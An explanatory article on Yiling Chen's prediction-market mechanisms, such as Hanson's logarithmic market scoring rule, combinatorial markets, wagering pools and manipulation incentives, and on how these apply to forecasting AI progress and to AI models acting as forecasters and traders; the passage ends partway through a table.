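# Yiling Chen's prediction market designs and the forecasting of AI

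## How does a subsidised market produce a forecast when few people trade?

Yiling Chen is a computer scientist at Harvard who designs ways of paying people for accurate forecasts. Her Harvard SEAS faculty page, *Yiling Chen*, lists her as Gordon McKay Professor of Computer Science and includes artificial intelligence as well as economics and computation among her research areas. Much of her work, nearly all of it with co-authors, concerns prediction markets.

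A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. For example, a contract might pay $1 if an AI system passes a named exam by the end of next year. Someone who puts the chance at 30% expects to profit by buying below 30 cents or selling above it, so the price can serve as a running estimate of the probability. In a stock market, such information is a by-product of trade. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) instead treats the forecast as the goal and trade as the means, so an operator who wants the information may sensibly lose money to obtain it.

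### Why a market can fall silent

Without a subsidy, people may not trade at all. Suppose Ann offers to sell for 40 cents a contract that Bob thinks is worth 50. Bob can only win what Ann loses, so he should ask what Ann knows that makes her want to sell. Ann should ask the same about anyone who wants to buy. In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved the no-trade theorem, which shows that this suspicion prevents every trade if traders are rational, start from the same view of the world and have nothing to gain except each other's money. Trade happens in real markets because some people trade for fun, to insure themselves or out of overconfidence, and informed traders can profit at their expense.

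A question about an obscure AI benchmark may attract few traders. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2007) describes this problem in thin markets, which have so few traders or so little money that their prices convey little information. A trader who posts an offer in a thin market reveals information with little chance that anyone will accept, so traders stay away, and their absence discourages others from joining.

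To get forecasts from markets with few traders, the economist Robin Hanson used a tool that statisticians already used for questioning a single expert, the proper scoring rule. This is a formula for paying forecasters under which they maximise their expected payment by reporting their true probability. Paying them in proportion to the probability they gave to whatever happened doesn't achieve this, because someone who believes 70% can raise their expected payment from 0.58 to 0.70 by claiming 100%. If the payment is instead based on the logarithm of that probability, the same person does best by reporting 70%.

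Hanson's market scoring rule passes this payment down a line of traders. The sponsor posts an opening forecast. Anyone may replace the current forecast with a new one and, once the outcome is known, receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's. In the logarithmic version, the LMSR, this comes to b·ln(new/old), where "new" and "old" are the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to the outcome that occurred, and b is a number the sponsor chooses. Traders have no control over the old forecast, so subtracting its score leaves their incentive to be honest intact, at least for a trader who acts only once. (Someone who plans to come back may have reason to mislead.)

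Each trader in effect pays off the one before. Chen and Vaughan (2010) explain in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* that the sponsor therefore pays only the difference between the last forecast's score and the first's. If the opening forecast treats n outcomes as equally likely, the sponsor's loss cannot exceed b·ln(n). Because the sponsor accepts this loss, traders as a group can profit, and the no-trade theorem does not apply. Traders also need not fear that the other side of the trade knows more than they do, since it is a program with no private information.

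Nobody has to type in probabilities. An equivalent version sells contracts through an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and trades with anyone. If traders hold q₁, …, qₙ contracts on the n outcomes, the program computes

C(q) = b·ln(e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

and charges each buyer the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of contract i is e^(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum of all n such terms, so the prices always add up to 1.

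### A yes/no question with b = 100

Suppose a sponsor opens a market on an AI milestone at a price of 0.5, with b = 100. A trader who thinks the milestone has a 0.8 probability buys "yes" contracts until the price reaches 0.8, which takes 138.6 contracts and costs 91.6. If the milestone arrives, the contracts pay 138.6, for a profit of 100·ln(0.8/0.5) = 47.0. If it does not, the trader loses the 91.6, which equals −100·ln(0.2/0.5). By the trader's estimate, the expected profit is 0.8 × 47.0 − 0.2 × 91.6 = 19.3, and it would be lower if the trader stopped short of 0.8 or went past it. The sponsor can lose at most 100·ln(2) = 69.3, however people trade.

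A month later, a second trader, who believes the probability is 0.6, lowers the price to match. This trader loses 28.8 if the answer is yes and gains 69.3 if it is no. If the answer is yes, the sponsor pays the first trader 47.0 and collects 28.8 from the second, for a net loss of 18.2. If it is no, the sponsor collects 91.6 from the first trader and pays the second 69.3, for a net gain of 22.3, because together the two traders moved the forecast away from the correct answer. Two traders were enough to produce a forecast that reflects both, and they never had to meet or agree on a price.

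The choice of b scales everything:

| b | Cost of moving 0.5 to 0.8 | Gain if yes | Expected profit at belief 0.8 | Sponsor's maximum loss | Price after someone spends 5 on "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 91.6 | 47.0 | 19.3 | 69.3 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 916.3 | 470.0 | 192.7 | 693.1 | 0.50 |

With b = 10, a small sum can move the forecast a long way, and the reward for careful research is 1.9. With b = 1,000, the reward is a hundred times larger, but a trader who believes 0.8 and has only 91.6 to spend can move the forecast only to 0.54. In their 2010 survey, Chen and Pennock call the choice of b "more art than science".

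The reward also depends on the current price. With b = 100, a trader who rightly corrects a forecast from 1% to 2% can expect to earn 0.39, about a fiftieth of the reward for a move from 50% to 80%. Sponsors might most want careful work on some AI questions about unlikely disasters, but the LMSR pays very little for correcting such forecasts unless b is very large. This follows from the formula, though Chen does not draw the conclusion in these papers.

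### What Chen and her co-authors added

Hanson had a mechanism that worked. Chen's early papers explain what kind of thing it is and which alternatives exist.

In the 2007 paper, Chen and Pennock imagine a market maker with a utility function for money, meaning a rule for how much it values each extra dollar at each level of wealth. It sets prices to keep its expected utility constant, not to make a profit. They prove that only two kinds of utility function keep its possible loss finite: those that are undefined below some level of wealth, and those with a ceiling but no floor, where utility falls without limit as losses grow but further gains add less and less. The LMSR is the member of this family with exponential utility, and b is its tolerance for risk, so a sponsor who raises b accepts more risk.

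The same paper shows that no other formula can give traders a deeper market at every price for the same maximum loss. A design that absorbs larger trades near even odds must absorb smaller ones at some other prices.

Chen and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan then connected these markets to "learning from expert advice", a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm assigns weights to several experts and shifts weight away from those who do badly. They treat each outcome as an expert and each trade as a report of how well the experts are doing. The LMSR's price formula is then the weight formula of a standard algorithm, Weighted Majority, with b as the inverse of the learning rate. A market with a small b adjusts its prices quickly but overreacts to single trades. Chen and Vaughan also prove that every market with a convex cost function corresponds to an algorithm in a well-known class, Follow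 the Regularized Leader, and vice versa. The guarantee is about how efficiently a market maker absorbs trades and does not ensure that the trades are well informed.

*An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* (2010) sets out five conditions that any reasonable market maker must meet. Splitting a purchase into parts must not change its cost, every contract must have a well-defined current price, buying a bundle must never make it cheaper, no trader may lock in a sure profit, and traders must be able to move prices to match any belief. These conditions imply that prices must come from a convex cost function, and that the prices traders can reach are exactly the weighted averages of the possible payoffs. A designer can therefore choose the contracts first and derive a market maker for them by convex optimisation. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan wanted such a method because the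 LMSR is computationally intractable for many bets on combinations of events.

### What AI markets run on

By 2010 the LMSR was the usual choice for automated forecasting markets, and Chen and Pennock name Microsoft and Yahoo! among its users. Large public exchanges in 2026, such as Kalshi and Polymarket, instead run order books, which match traders' own offers to buy and sell. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) lists Kalshi as using an order book and Polymarket as having used one since 2022. Before that, Polymarket used a constant-product market maker, a relative of Hanson's LMSR that is common on blockchains. Two benchmarks that test AI forecasters on questions from real markets, *Prediction Arena* (2026) and *Foresight Arena* (2026), mistakenly call the LMSR the theoretical foundation of modern platforms; the first names Kalshi and Polymarket, the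 second Polymarket. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, traces blockchain market makers back to Hanson, which may be where the confusion started.

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why exchanges prefer order books. An LMSR needs an upfront subsidy for every question, which is impractical for an exchange with thousands of questions. Its formula also cannot change after launch, while human and algorithmic dealers can revise their offers when news breaks. Finally, American derivatives regulation assumes an order book. Kagan works at Kalshi's research arm, so this is partly an exchange explaining its own choice, but the first reason follows directly from the LMSR's maximum loss, b·ln(n).

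Manifold, a site that uses play money called mana, is the main place where questions about AI still get a subsidised automated market maker. *Market details*, an early copy of the site's documentation, describes a pool of "yes" and "no" shares whose weighted geometric mean stays constant through every trade. If a market opens at 50%, this keeps the product of the two share counts constant. The question's creator paid a 100-mana fee into the pool, and according to Manifold's *What is the liquidity pool?*, both users and the company can add more. *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares*, a user's proposal from October 2025, confirms that yes/no questions still worked this way.

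A numerical example illustrates Chen and Pennock's trade-off. In an even constant-product pool of 100 mana, a bet of 50 on "yes" raises the price from 0.50 to 0.69. The same bet would raise the price only to 0.65 in an LMSR with the same maximum loss. At prices below about 0.14 or above about 0.86, the constant-product pool is the deeper of the two, which gives it some advantage for questions about unlikely events.

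### Accuracy and profit on an order book

The mistake in the benchmark papers matters to anyone who uses profits to measure forecasting skill. Under the LMSR, a trader who moves the price to her own forecast earns, on average, exactly the amount by which her score beats the old price's. Profits in an order book need not match accuracy in this way. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the price is 0.5, the true chance is 0.6 and a forecaster says 0.9. She is further from the truth than the market, but she buys "yes" and makes money on average. Gu and colleagues also construct cases with three outcomes in which a forecaster who is more accurate than the market loses money, because she bets it all on the outcome where she and the price disagree most.

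Their first theorem says how to bet so that greater accuracy always pays. For each proper scoring rule there is a matching bet. Under the quadratic rule, for instance, the forecaster buys contracts in proportion to the difference between her probability and the price. The expected profit of that bet is then

(forecaster's score − market's score) + divergence − slippage

The divergence measures how far the forecast lies from the price and is never negative. Slippage is the extra cost a trader incurs when a large order uses up the best offers and has to be filled at worse ones. In an LMSR market the two cancel exactly, leaving only the difference in scores. On an order book they need not cancel, so a trader whose forecast is far from the price can profit from divergence alone. The theorem guarantees the more accurate forecaster a profit only where divergence is at least as large as slippage.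 A second theorem shows that any other strategy with the same guarantee is essentially this one. For a single yes/no question, the strategy requires little more than betting on the side of the price where one's forecast lies, so the result matters more when there are three or more outcomes.

Gu and colleagues tested the bets on 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models. One version of GPT-5.5 scored worse than the market but still earned a simulated return of 16.8%, all of it due to divergence. The simulation assumed that bets never move prices, which is doubtful in a thin market. In a live trial on Kalshi, a Gemini 3 agent turned $200 into $360.67 in 26 days. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return falls from 80% to 24%, and a $200 stake is too small to show much about slippage. A study of human and automated traders on Polymarket, quoted in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction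 Markets?*, found that profit depends more on getting a good price than on picking the right side. An AI model that tops a trading leaderboard may therefore be good at forecasting or only at trading.

### How much money AI questions attract

Trading on prediction markets is now heavy overall, but very little of it concerns AI. ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026) reports a volume of $19.46 billion for a single week in late September 2026, with 80.5% of it on Kalshi. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) found that sports, politics and cryptocurrency made up about nine-tenths of trading on both big exchanges between July 2024 and spring 2026.

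The busiest regular AI question is which company or model will top a public leaderboard at the end of the month. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) compiles the volumes from the exchanges' data. Monthly volume on Polymarket peaked at $36.3 million in December 2025, then fell to $22.3 million in June 2026 and $4.2 million in September. Volume on Kalshi's version was $254,000 that September. That one week of trading across all topics was more than 4,000 times September's volume on both versions of the AI question combined.

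Even these figures overstate how much money changes hands in the AI markets. Pew counts each contract at the $1 it might pay, whatever the buyer paid for it. The trading record in Struct's *Will Mistral have the best AI model at the end of January* includes trades of 1,000 shares at a tenth of a cent each, so a trade worth one dollar adds $1,000 to a total counted this way. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January* shows that $7.5 million of the $29.0 million total in the January 2026 market was on Meituan, a Chinese delivery company whose chance ended at 0%.

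A forecaster needs depth, the amount one can trade now without moving the price much. For one daily leaderboard question in April 2026, Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17 style control off* lists $64,000 of available liquidity across 25 contracts, with $8,000 of it on the favourite. The number of traders can also be small, and Struct's *Will OpenAI have the third best AI model* lists only 221. In August 2026, Kalshi's year-end question on the best coding model had no bids for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. An LMSR would have quoted a price for all three companies.

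The gap between buying and selling prices similarly weakens forecasts in markets where people do trade. An undated snapshot of Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* shows a 7% chance that the valuation will fall between $2.00 and $2.25 trillion. Buying "yes" cost 11.1 cents and buying "no" cost 96.8 cents. Anyone whose estimate lay between 3.2% and 11.1% could not expect to profit from either trade, so the displayed 7% stood for that whole range.

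On the real-money exchanges, traders' standing offers supply the liquidity for AI questions, and nobody puts up an LMSR-style stake for each one. An exchange can also subsidise a market by paying dealers to keep such offers in place. This narrows the gap between buying and selling prices, but it rewards dealers for being present whether or not they know anything. A foundation or government that wanted a forecast of a neglected AI risk would have to fund the market itself, and with the LMSR it would know the most it could lose.

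### Twenty-two hypotheses and 39 traders

Chen helped to test roughly that arrangement, with a small group of experts trading against a subsidised market maker, though the questions were about social science. The American defence research agency DARPA was funding large online experiments on what makes groups innovate. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* (2021), Viganola, Buckles and colleagues, including Chen, opened markets on whether the data from these experiments would support each of 22 hypotheses. A hypothesis counted as supported only if the effect went in the predicted direction and the data favoured the hypothesis over its rival by at least ten to one.

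The markets used an LMSR with b = 50 and contracts that paid 100 points. Each participant received 10,000 points, worth $25, for these questions and the same amount for a second set of markets on the size of the effects. The LMSR limited the sponsor's loss to about $8.70 on each yes/no question. Pushing one price from 50% to 80% cost about 4,600 points, so each trader began with enough for two such moves across the 22 questions. The organisers had hoped for at least 50 traders and got 39, most of them academics. Before trading, all 39 also gave their probabilities in a survey, and a quadratic scoring rule decided the prize.

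The data supported six of the 22 hypotheses, but the average final price was 58%, so the traders were far too optimistic. Final prices had a correlation of 0.31 with the outcomes, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17), and they were no more accurate than the survey. Prices averaged over the second half of the trading period had a correlation of 0.48 and were more accurate than the survey, which suggests that late trades were adding noise to thinly traded prices. The team had planned that comparison as a robustness check, and with 22 questions it is weak evidence.

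Based on the published figures, the final prices had a mean squared error of 0.275, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have had if nobody had traded and every price had stayed at 50%. At those final prices, the LMSR formula implies that the market maker gained about 6,000 points, or about $15, so the sponsor collected money from the experts it had offered to pay for information.

Other subsidised markets among researchers have done better. Viganola and colleagues report that in four earlier projects on whether published studies would replicate, market prices predicted the outcome correctly in 76 of 104 cases, and surveys did so in 68 of 103. Those traders could look up the original study's results, and a weak original result is a good sign that a replication will fail. The DARPA traders were predicting new experiments, so they had no earlier results to look up. Forecasts of AI progress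 probably include both kinds of question. Traders predicting next month's leaderboard score can consult a long record of past scores, but there may be no record to help them predict when a new capability will first appear. A larger b cannot add information that no trader has.

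## How can forecasts on linked questions and from many forecasters be combined?

Separate markets give traders no way to report what they know about how questions relate to each other. Suppose a contract on an AI milestone arriving by the end of 2028 trades at 40 cents, and one on the same milestone arriving by the end of 2030 trades at 35. These prices are inconsistent, because a milestone that arrives by 2028 has also arrived by 2030. A trader can buy "yes" on 2030 for 35 cents and "no" on 2028 for 60. If the milestone arrives by the end of 2028, the "yes" pays a dollar. If it arrives after 2030 or never, the "no" pays a dollar. If it arrives in between, both pay, so the trader always gets back at least a dollar for 95 cents.

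Such a trade, which makes money whatever happens, is called arbitrage. The profit here is 5.3%, but the trader may have to wait until the end of 2028 to collect it. Starting from December 2026, that is about 2.5% a year before fees, so a contradiction of this size could easily persist.

A combinatorial market prevents a later deadline from being priced below an earlier one by pricing joint outcomes. In this example there are three: the milestone arrives by 2028, in 2029 or 2030, or after 2030 or never. Suppose an LMSR prices them at 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60, so that "by 2030" costs 0.40. If a trader raises "by 2028" to 0.40, the other two prices shrink in proportion, to 0.086 and 0.514. "By 2030" then rises to 0.486, although nobody has traded it. Its price always includes the price of "by 2028", so it can never be lower.

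### Why prices become hard to compute

Twenty yes/no questions have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 joint outcomes, but one LMSR over all of them needs no more subsidy than twenty separate markets. With b = 100 in every market, the sponsor can lose at most 100·ln(2²⁰) = 1,386 either way. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) credit Hanson with this observation in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*.

The obstacle is computing the prices, each of which is one sum over joint outcomes divided by another. A computer can add up a million terms, but each additional question doubles the number of terms. In an example from the 2008 paper, the winners of the 50 American states in a presidential election have about 10¹⁵ joint outcomes.

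Chen and her co-authors proved that LMSR pricing is "#P-hard" even when traders may place only certain very simple bets, such as that two events will both happen, or that at least one of them will. The same is true in a market on a ranking, whether people bet that one competitor will finish ahead of another or that a competitor will finish in a given place. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle for which even finding one may be difficult. Nobody knows a fast method for any such problem.

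The proof for "at least one of two events" uses market prices to count the solutions to a logic puzzle. The puzzle has N yes/no unknowns and k clauses, each of the form "X or Y", and a trader buys b·ln(2ᴺ) contracts on each clause in turn. Each purchase multiplies the weight of every joint outcome that satisfies the clause by 2ᴺ, so an outcome that satisfies all k clauses has a final weight of 2ᵏᴺ. If a solution exists, all the failing outcomes together weigh less than one solution, so dividing the total weight by 2ᵏᴺ and rounding down gives the number of solutions. The total can be calculated from the prices quoted along the way, so a market maker that could quote those prices quickly could also be used to count the solutions quickly.

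This is a worst-case result, and some markets have a structure that makes pricing easier. Chen, Goel and Pennock found a fast, exact method for pricing certain bets on knockout tournaments. A different market maker may not help, because *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) proves that bets on two-event formulas are also #P-hard to price for a market maker with logarithmic utility.

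Deadlines are much easier, because twenty deadlines for one milestone divide a single timeline and leave only 21 possible outcomes. Even a separate outcome for each day is manageable. In *Designing Automated Market Makers for Combinatorial Securities*, Hossain, Wang and Yu (2024) arrange the outcomes in a tree whose branches store the total weight of blocks of outcomes. Any range of dates can be built from a few blocks, so the time needed to price it grows only with the logarithm of the number of days. Over ten years, that means a few dozen steps instead of 3,650. They also prove that no such saving exists for an LMSR that must accept arbitrary yes/no combinations.

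### Approximate prices that don't ruin the sponsor

Approximation is an obvious response, but traders can exploit careless approximations. Chen, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) warn in *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* that the sponsor's loss can then become very large or even infinite.

The convex-optimisation framework shows which pricing errors are safe. Exact prices are weighted averages of the possible payoffs, but describing the full set of these averages may take a vast number of conditions. Abernethy and colleagues therefore replace it with a larger, simpler set. For example, in a market on a ranking, the chances that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A cannot add up to more than 2, because at most two of these can be true. A market maker can enforce many conditions of this kind quickly, even if they don't rule out every contradiction.

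Traders may then occasionally find a sure profit, but the sponsor's loss stays bounded because the larger set still contains every possible payoff. If the set left out the payoff that occurred, a trader who knew the result could keep buying securities for less than their value, without limit. Miroslav Dudík and colleagues built on this idea to let people trade almost any combination they could define. PredictWise's election market and Microsoft's Prediction Service used their method.

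### Linked questions in practice

SciCast, a public site for forecasts about science and technology, was a working combinatorial market. George Mason University ran it until 2015 with funding from IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Volunteers could change the probability that one event would happen if another did, and an LMSR then updated the probabilities of connected questions. SciCast stored direct links between only some of its questions to keep the computation manageable.

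Questions about AI risk often need such links. Someone might want to know how likely a catastrophe is if governments sign an AI treaty, and how likely if they don't. Manifold and Metaculus (a forecasting site without trading) have both handled conditional questions by cancelling the bets or forecasts on a question if its condition fails. So if a treaty has a 10% chance of being signed, careful work on the "treaty" question will count only one time in ten.

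Forecasts on conditional questions can also contradict the forecast on the unconditional one. If forecasters put the chance of a treaty at 10%, and the risk at 5% with a treaty and 12% without, the overall risk should be 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 12% = 11.3%. The forecast on a separate question about the overall risk could still be 8%. A combinatorial market would remove the contradiction, but it would not show how a treaty affects the risk. Governments might sign a treaty only after a near-disaster, so the risk could be higher in worlds with a treaty even if the treaty lowers it.

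Polymarket gives each contract its own order book and relies largely on arbitrageurs to keep related prices consistent. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025) estimate that traders made $39.6 million from arbitrage on markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. Nearly all of it came from within single markets, for example from buying "no" on every candidate in a race when the "yes" prices added up to more than $1. The arbitrage profits they list between separate markets total only about $95,000.

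The researchers had a language model check 46,360 pairs of American election markets for logical links, then reviewed the candidates by hand and accepted 13. They compared only markets with the same end date, so they could not have found a pair with deadlines in 2028 and 2030. The small total is therefore little evidence of how consistent forecasts are across different deadlines.

In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) estimate the profit from sets of mutually exclusive outcomes at $1.12 million for events listed up to the end of 2025, far below the roughly $29 million in the comparable part of Saguillo and colleagues' earlier estimate. Saguillo and colleagues treated purchases up to about an hour apart as one arbitrage. Gebele and colleagues' total comes almost entirely from one strategy, for which they counted only complete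 sets bought within about ten seconds of being cashed in. Someone who buys two contracts an hour apart may have changed their mind, so the lower figure is probably closer to deliberate arbitrage, though it will miss slow arbitrageurs.

Gebele and colleagues also found that a swap offered by Polymarket seems to reduce mispricing. In a three-way race, a trader can exchange "no" on A and "no" on B for a dollar plus "yes" on C, which pays the same whoever wins. Polymarket offers no swap in the opposite direction. In order books from April and May 2026, mispricing was much rarer on the side with the swap, where arbitrageurs can get their money back at once.

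The same tool would work for questions that differ only in their deadlines. Holding "yes by 2030" and "no by 2028" pays the same amount as holding a dollar and a contract on the event happening in 2029 or 2030. If an exchange let traders swap the first pair for the second, arbitrageurs would avoid the two-year wait.

### A pool that pays people to be in the middle

Consistent prices can still be wrong together, so it also matters how well a mechanism combines different people's forecasts of the same event. A wagering mechanism does this in one round. Each participant states a probability and a stake, and money moves from worse forecasts to better ones. In 2008 Nicolas Lambert, Chen and co-authors proposed a family of such pools, which Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, summarise in one formula:

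payout = stake × (own score − stake-weighted average of everyone's scores)

The payouts add up to zero, so the pool needs no sponsor. With a proper scoring rule, participants maximise their expected payout by reporting their true beliefs, as long as they don't revise those beliefs on seeing each other's reports.

Suppose three people stake 10 each on forecasts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the score is 1 − (outcome − p)², where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the answer is yes, the scores are 0.99, 0.84 and 0.51, which average 0.78. The middle forecaster receives 10 × (0.84 − 0.78) = 0.6. If the answer is no, the scores are 0.19, 0.64 and 0.91, which average 0.58, and the middle forecaster again receives 0.6.

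The sure profit comes from the other two people's disagreement. Under this rule, the average of their scores is always lower than the score of their average forecast. If they forecast 0.9 and 0.3, any report between 0.50 and about 0.67 makes money whatever happens. Someone who knows nothing about the question but can roughly guess the others' forecasts can therefore make money without contributing any information.

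In 2014 Chen, Nikhil Devanur, Pennock and Vaughan removed this arbitrage. Their version compares each person's score with the score of the others' average forecast, instead of the average of the others' scores:

| Forecast | Original, if yes | Original, if no | Repaired, if yes | Repaired, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +2.10 | −3.90 | +1.95 | −4.05 |
| 0.6 | +0.60 | +0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −2.70 | +3.30 | −2.85 | +3.15 |
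| Left for the operator | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

After the repair, the pool no longer has a property called normality, which requires my expected payout to fall when a rival's forecast improves in my view. Suppose I believe an event has a probability of 0.5 and my two rivals forecast probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. Their average matches my forecast, so I expect to gain nothing. If the first rival moves from 0.3 to 0.5, that forecast improves in my view, but the rivals' average rises to 0.6 and I now expect a profit because their errors no longer cancel out.

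### Language models that stake on their own answers

Luo and colleagues adapted these pools to language models in a design called WALLA. In the 2008 pool, participants who expect to beat the average should stake as much as possible and everyone else should stake nothing, so the operator learns little from the stakes about how much each participant knows. WALLA adds a charge that grows with the square of the stake. This makes the best stake proportional to a model's expected advantage over the others, so the operator can use the stakes as weights in a combined forecast. The operator may have to add money, up to a limit that doesn't depend on the number of models. One version of WALLA allows arbitrage, and the other gives up normality.

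In the tests, a small network attached to each model learned from past payouts how much to stake. One experiment used eight copies of a medical model and gave a relevant research abstract to only one of them for each question. An equally weighted average of the copies was 67.2% accurate, while WALLA was 87.1% accurate, about the same as the informed copy alone.

An artificial forecasting task was harder. The private evidence often made the right forecast less certain, so weighting models by their confidence favoured the uninformed ones. With twelve copies, WALLA's forecasts were 24.0 points from the correct probabilities on a 100-point scale, compared with 40.8 for equal weights and 7.9 for a central system that could read every model's internal state. Luo and colleagues say that WALLA matches centralised methods, which is roughly true of their quiz questions but not of this task. They used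 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far weaker than current ones. They also trained only the stakes, so no model could misreport its forecast, and only the theory supports the honesty guarantee.

### Can AI traders learn from prices?

In a market, traders must work out from prices what the others know. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested whether language models can do this. Three models traded through an LMSR on a yes/no question. Three yes/no signals determined the answer, and each trader saw only some of them. The experiment had four versions, and two theorems published in 2012, one by Michael Ostrovsky and one by Chen and co-authors, imply that rational traders should reach the right price in all of them.

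In the two easier versions, the median market's final probability for the right answer was close to 100%. In the third, where the answer was yes only if all three signals were positive, it was 73%. In the hardest version, each trader saw two of the three signals, and the answer was yes only if exactly two were positive. All three were positive, so the right answer was no. Each trader started at 50%, and the last could find the answer only by reasoning that the previous trader would have moved the price if the unseen signal had been negative. The median price stayed at 50%.

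These results come from 1,772 markets in January 2026. Public messages and longer trading didn't help, and neither did telling the models about earlier results, which Galanis tried in another 1,728 markets. In April he ran 576 more with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier versions but failed about as often in the hardest one, although prices now tended to end near 0.5 instead of being confidently wrong. Labs have since released stronger models, which may do better.

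### What shared errors do to a pool

Galanis gave his traders different information, but many AI forecasters have nearly the same information and similar training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran LMSR markets among ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The copies had to choose between a true and a false answer to each question about a common misconception.

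The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70. If N forecasters have equally large errors with correlation ρ, their average is as good as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. Markets with 5 to 40 copies did no better. Between models from different developers the correlation fell to 0.40, which makes ten forecasters worth about 2.2 and any number of them at most 2.5.

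Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a stage of training that teaches a model to favour the answers people prefer. In one 70-billion-parameter model, this stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. It also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, so skipping it would be a poor way to get diversity. Questions about misconceptions probably exaggerate the problem, since many models would pick up a widespread mistake from their training data.

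Evidence from real forecasting questions is more encouraging about small, mixed pools. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied 70 AI forecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. They divided the comparisons into 16 groups and looked for pairs of weaker forecasters that could match the strongest in their group. An average group had about 70 pairs, and with weights learned from earlier data, at least one pair succeeded in 11 of the groups. Adding more models did not reliably help.

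Shared errors also make a combined forecast overconfident if the forecasts are treated as independent. Suppose ten models each forecast 70% on a question that started at 50%. If each had independent evidence, together they would justify a forecast above 99.9%. If the ten are worth only 1.4 independent forecasters, the figure is about 77%. This problem may be especially serious for questions about AI progress, because models learn about the subject from much the same articles and forecasts, though none of these experiments tested that.

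An equal-weight average counts every copy of a model as a new opinion. An LMSR market at least doesn't pay for the repetition, because once one copy has moved the price to its forecast, another copy that trades only to that same forecast earns nothing.

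## When does it pay to mislead a forecasting market?

The LMSR gives people who trade only once a reason to be honest. Traders may not have that reason if they can trade again later, gain from the price itself, or influence the outcome.

### Bluffing now to profit later

Someone who trades twice can push the price the wrong way, wait for others to follow, and then profit by correcting it. In *Gaming Prediction Markets* (2009), Chen, Dimitrov, Hanson and five colleagues worked out when this is profitable.

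Whether it pays to mislead the market depends on how the traders' private signals are related. Signals are conditionally independent if they are unrelated once the true answer is fixed. In the paper's example, a batch of products contains either good or bad materials, and each buyer sees only whether their own product breaks. Two buyers' experiences are related only because both reflect the materials. Signals are unconditionally independent if they are unrelated before the answer is fixed but jointly determine it, roughly as votes determine an election.

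The paper does not discuss AI, but AI questions can illustrate both cases. Testers of the same finished model have nearly conditionally independent signals, because each test is a noisy measurement of the same fact. Traders have unconditionally independent signals about whether two labs will both release a certain kind of model by June if the labs plan separately and each trader knows only one lab's plan.

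Suppose each lab has a 50% chance of releasing, so the market opens at 0.25, with b = 100. Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. Alice knows her lab will not release, so the answer is no. If she lowers the price to zero at once, she earns 28.8. She could instead pretend her lab will release and raise the price to 0.5, which loses her 40.5. If Bob's lab is going to release, he will raise the price further, and she can then bet on no at the higher price.

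Bob can't simply believe her, because he would then raise the price to 1 and her profit from correcting it would be unlimited. Chen and her co-authors solve a coin-flip version of this game in which Alice can only be honest or pretend to have good news. With these numbers, she bluffs a third of the time when her news is bad. Bob allows for this and raises the price only to 0.75. Alice's second trade then earns 138.6 if Bob's lab is releasing and nothing if it isn't. After subtracting her loss on the bluff, she averages 28.8, the same as if she had been honest. The final price is correct, but until Alice returns, the market may show a 75% chance of something she knows won't happen.

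When signals are unconditionally independent and anyone trades more than once, honest trading is generally not an equilibrium, because at least one trader could do better by departing from it. If trading can go on indefinitely, no equilibrium reveals all the information after a finite number of trades. Gao, Zhang and Chen later studied markets with a fixed, known trading order in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*. They found that if one trader's last turn comes after another's, the later trader reveals nothing until the other has finished, so everyone tries to delay.

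When traders' signals are conditionally independent, bluffing lowers a trader's expected profit. Suppose a model is equally likely to have or lack some capability, and Alice and Bob each run a test that is right 80% of the time. Alice's test is positive, but she moves the price to 0.2 instead of 0.8. This costs her 83.2 in expected profit. When she trades again after Bob trades, she recovers only 56.0 on average, because Bob's test was probably positive too and he has already collected part of the reward for correcting her lie. Chen and her co-authors prove that in the only equilibrium of such markets, everyone trades honestly at their first opportunity.

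The two cases also differ in when an honest trader would choose to act, if each person trades once:

| Expected profit (b = 100) | Two labs' separate plans | Two tests of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Trading first | 21.6 | 19.3 |
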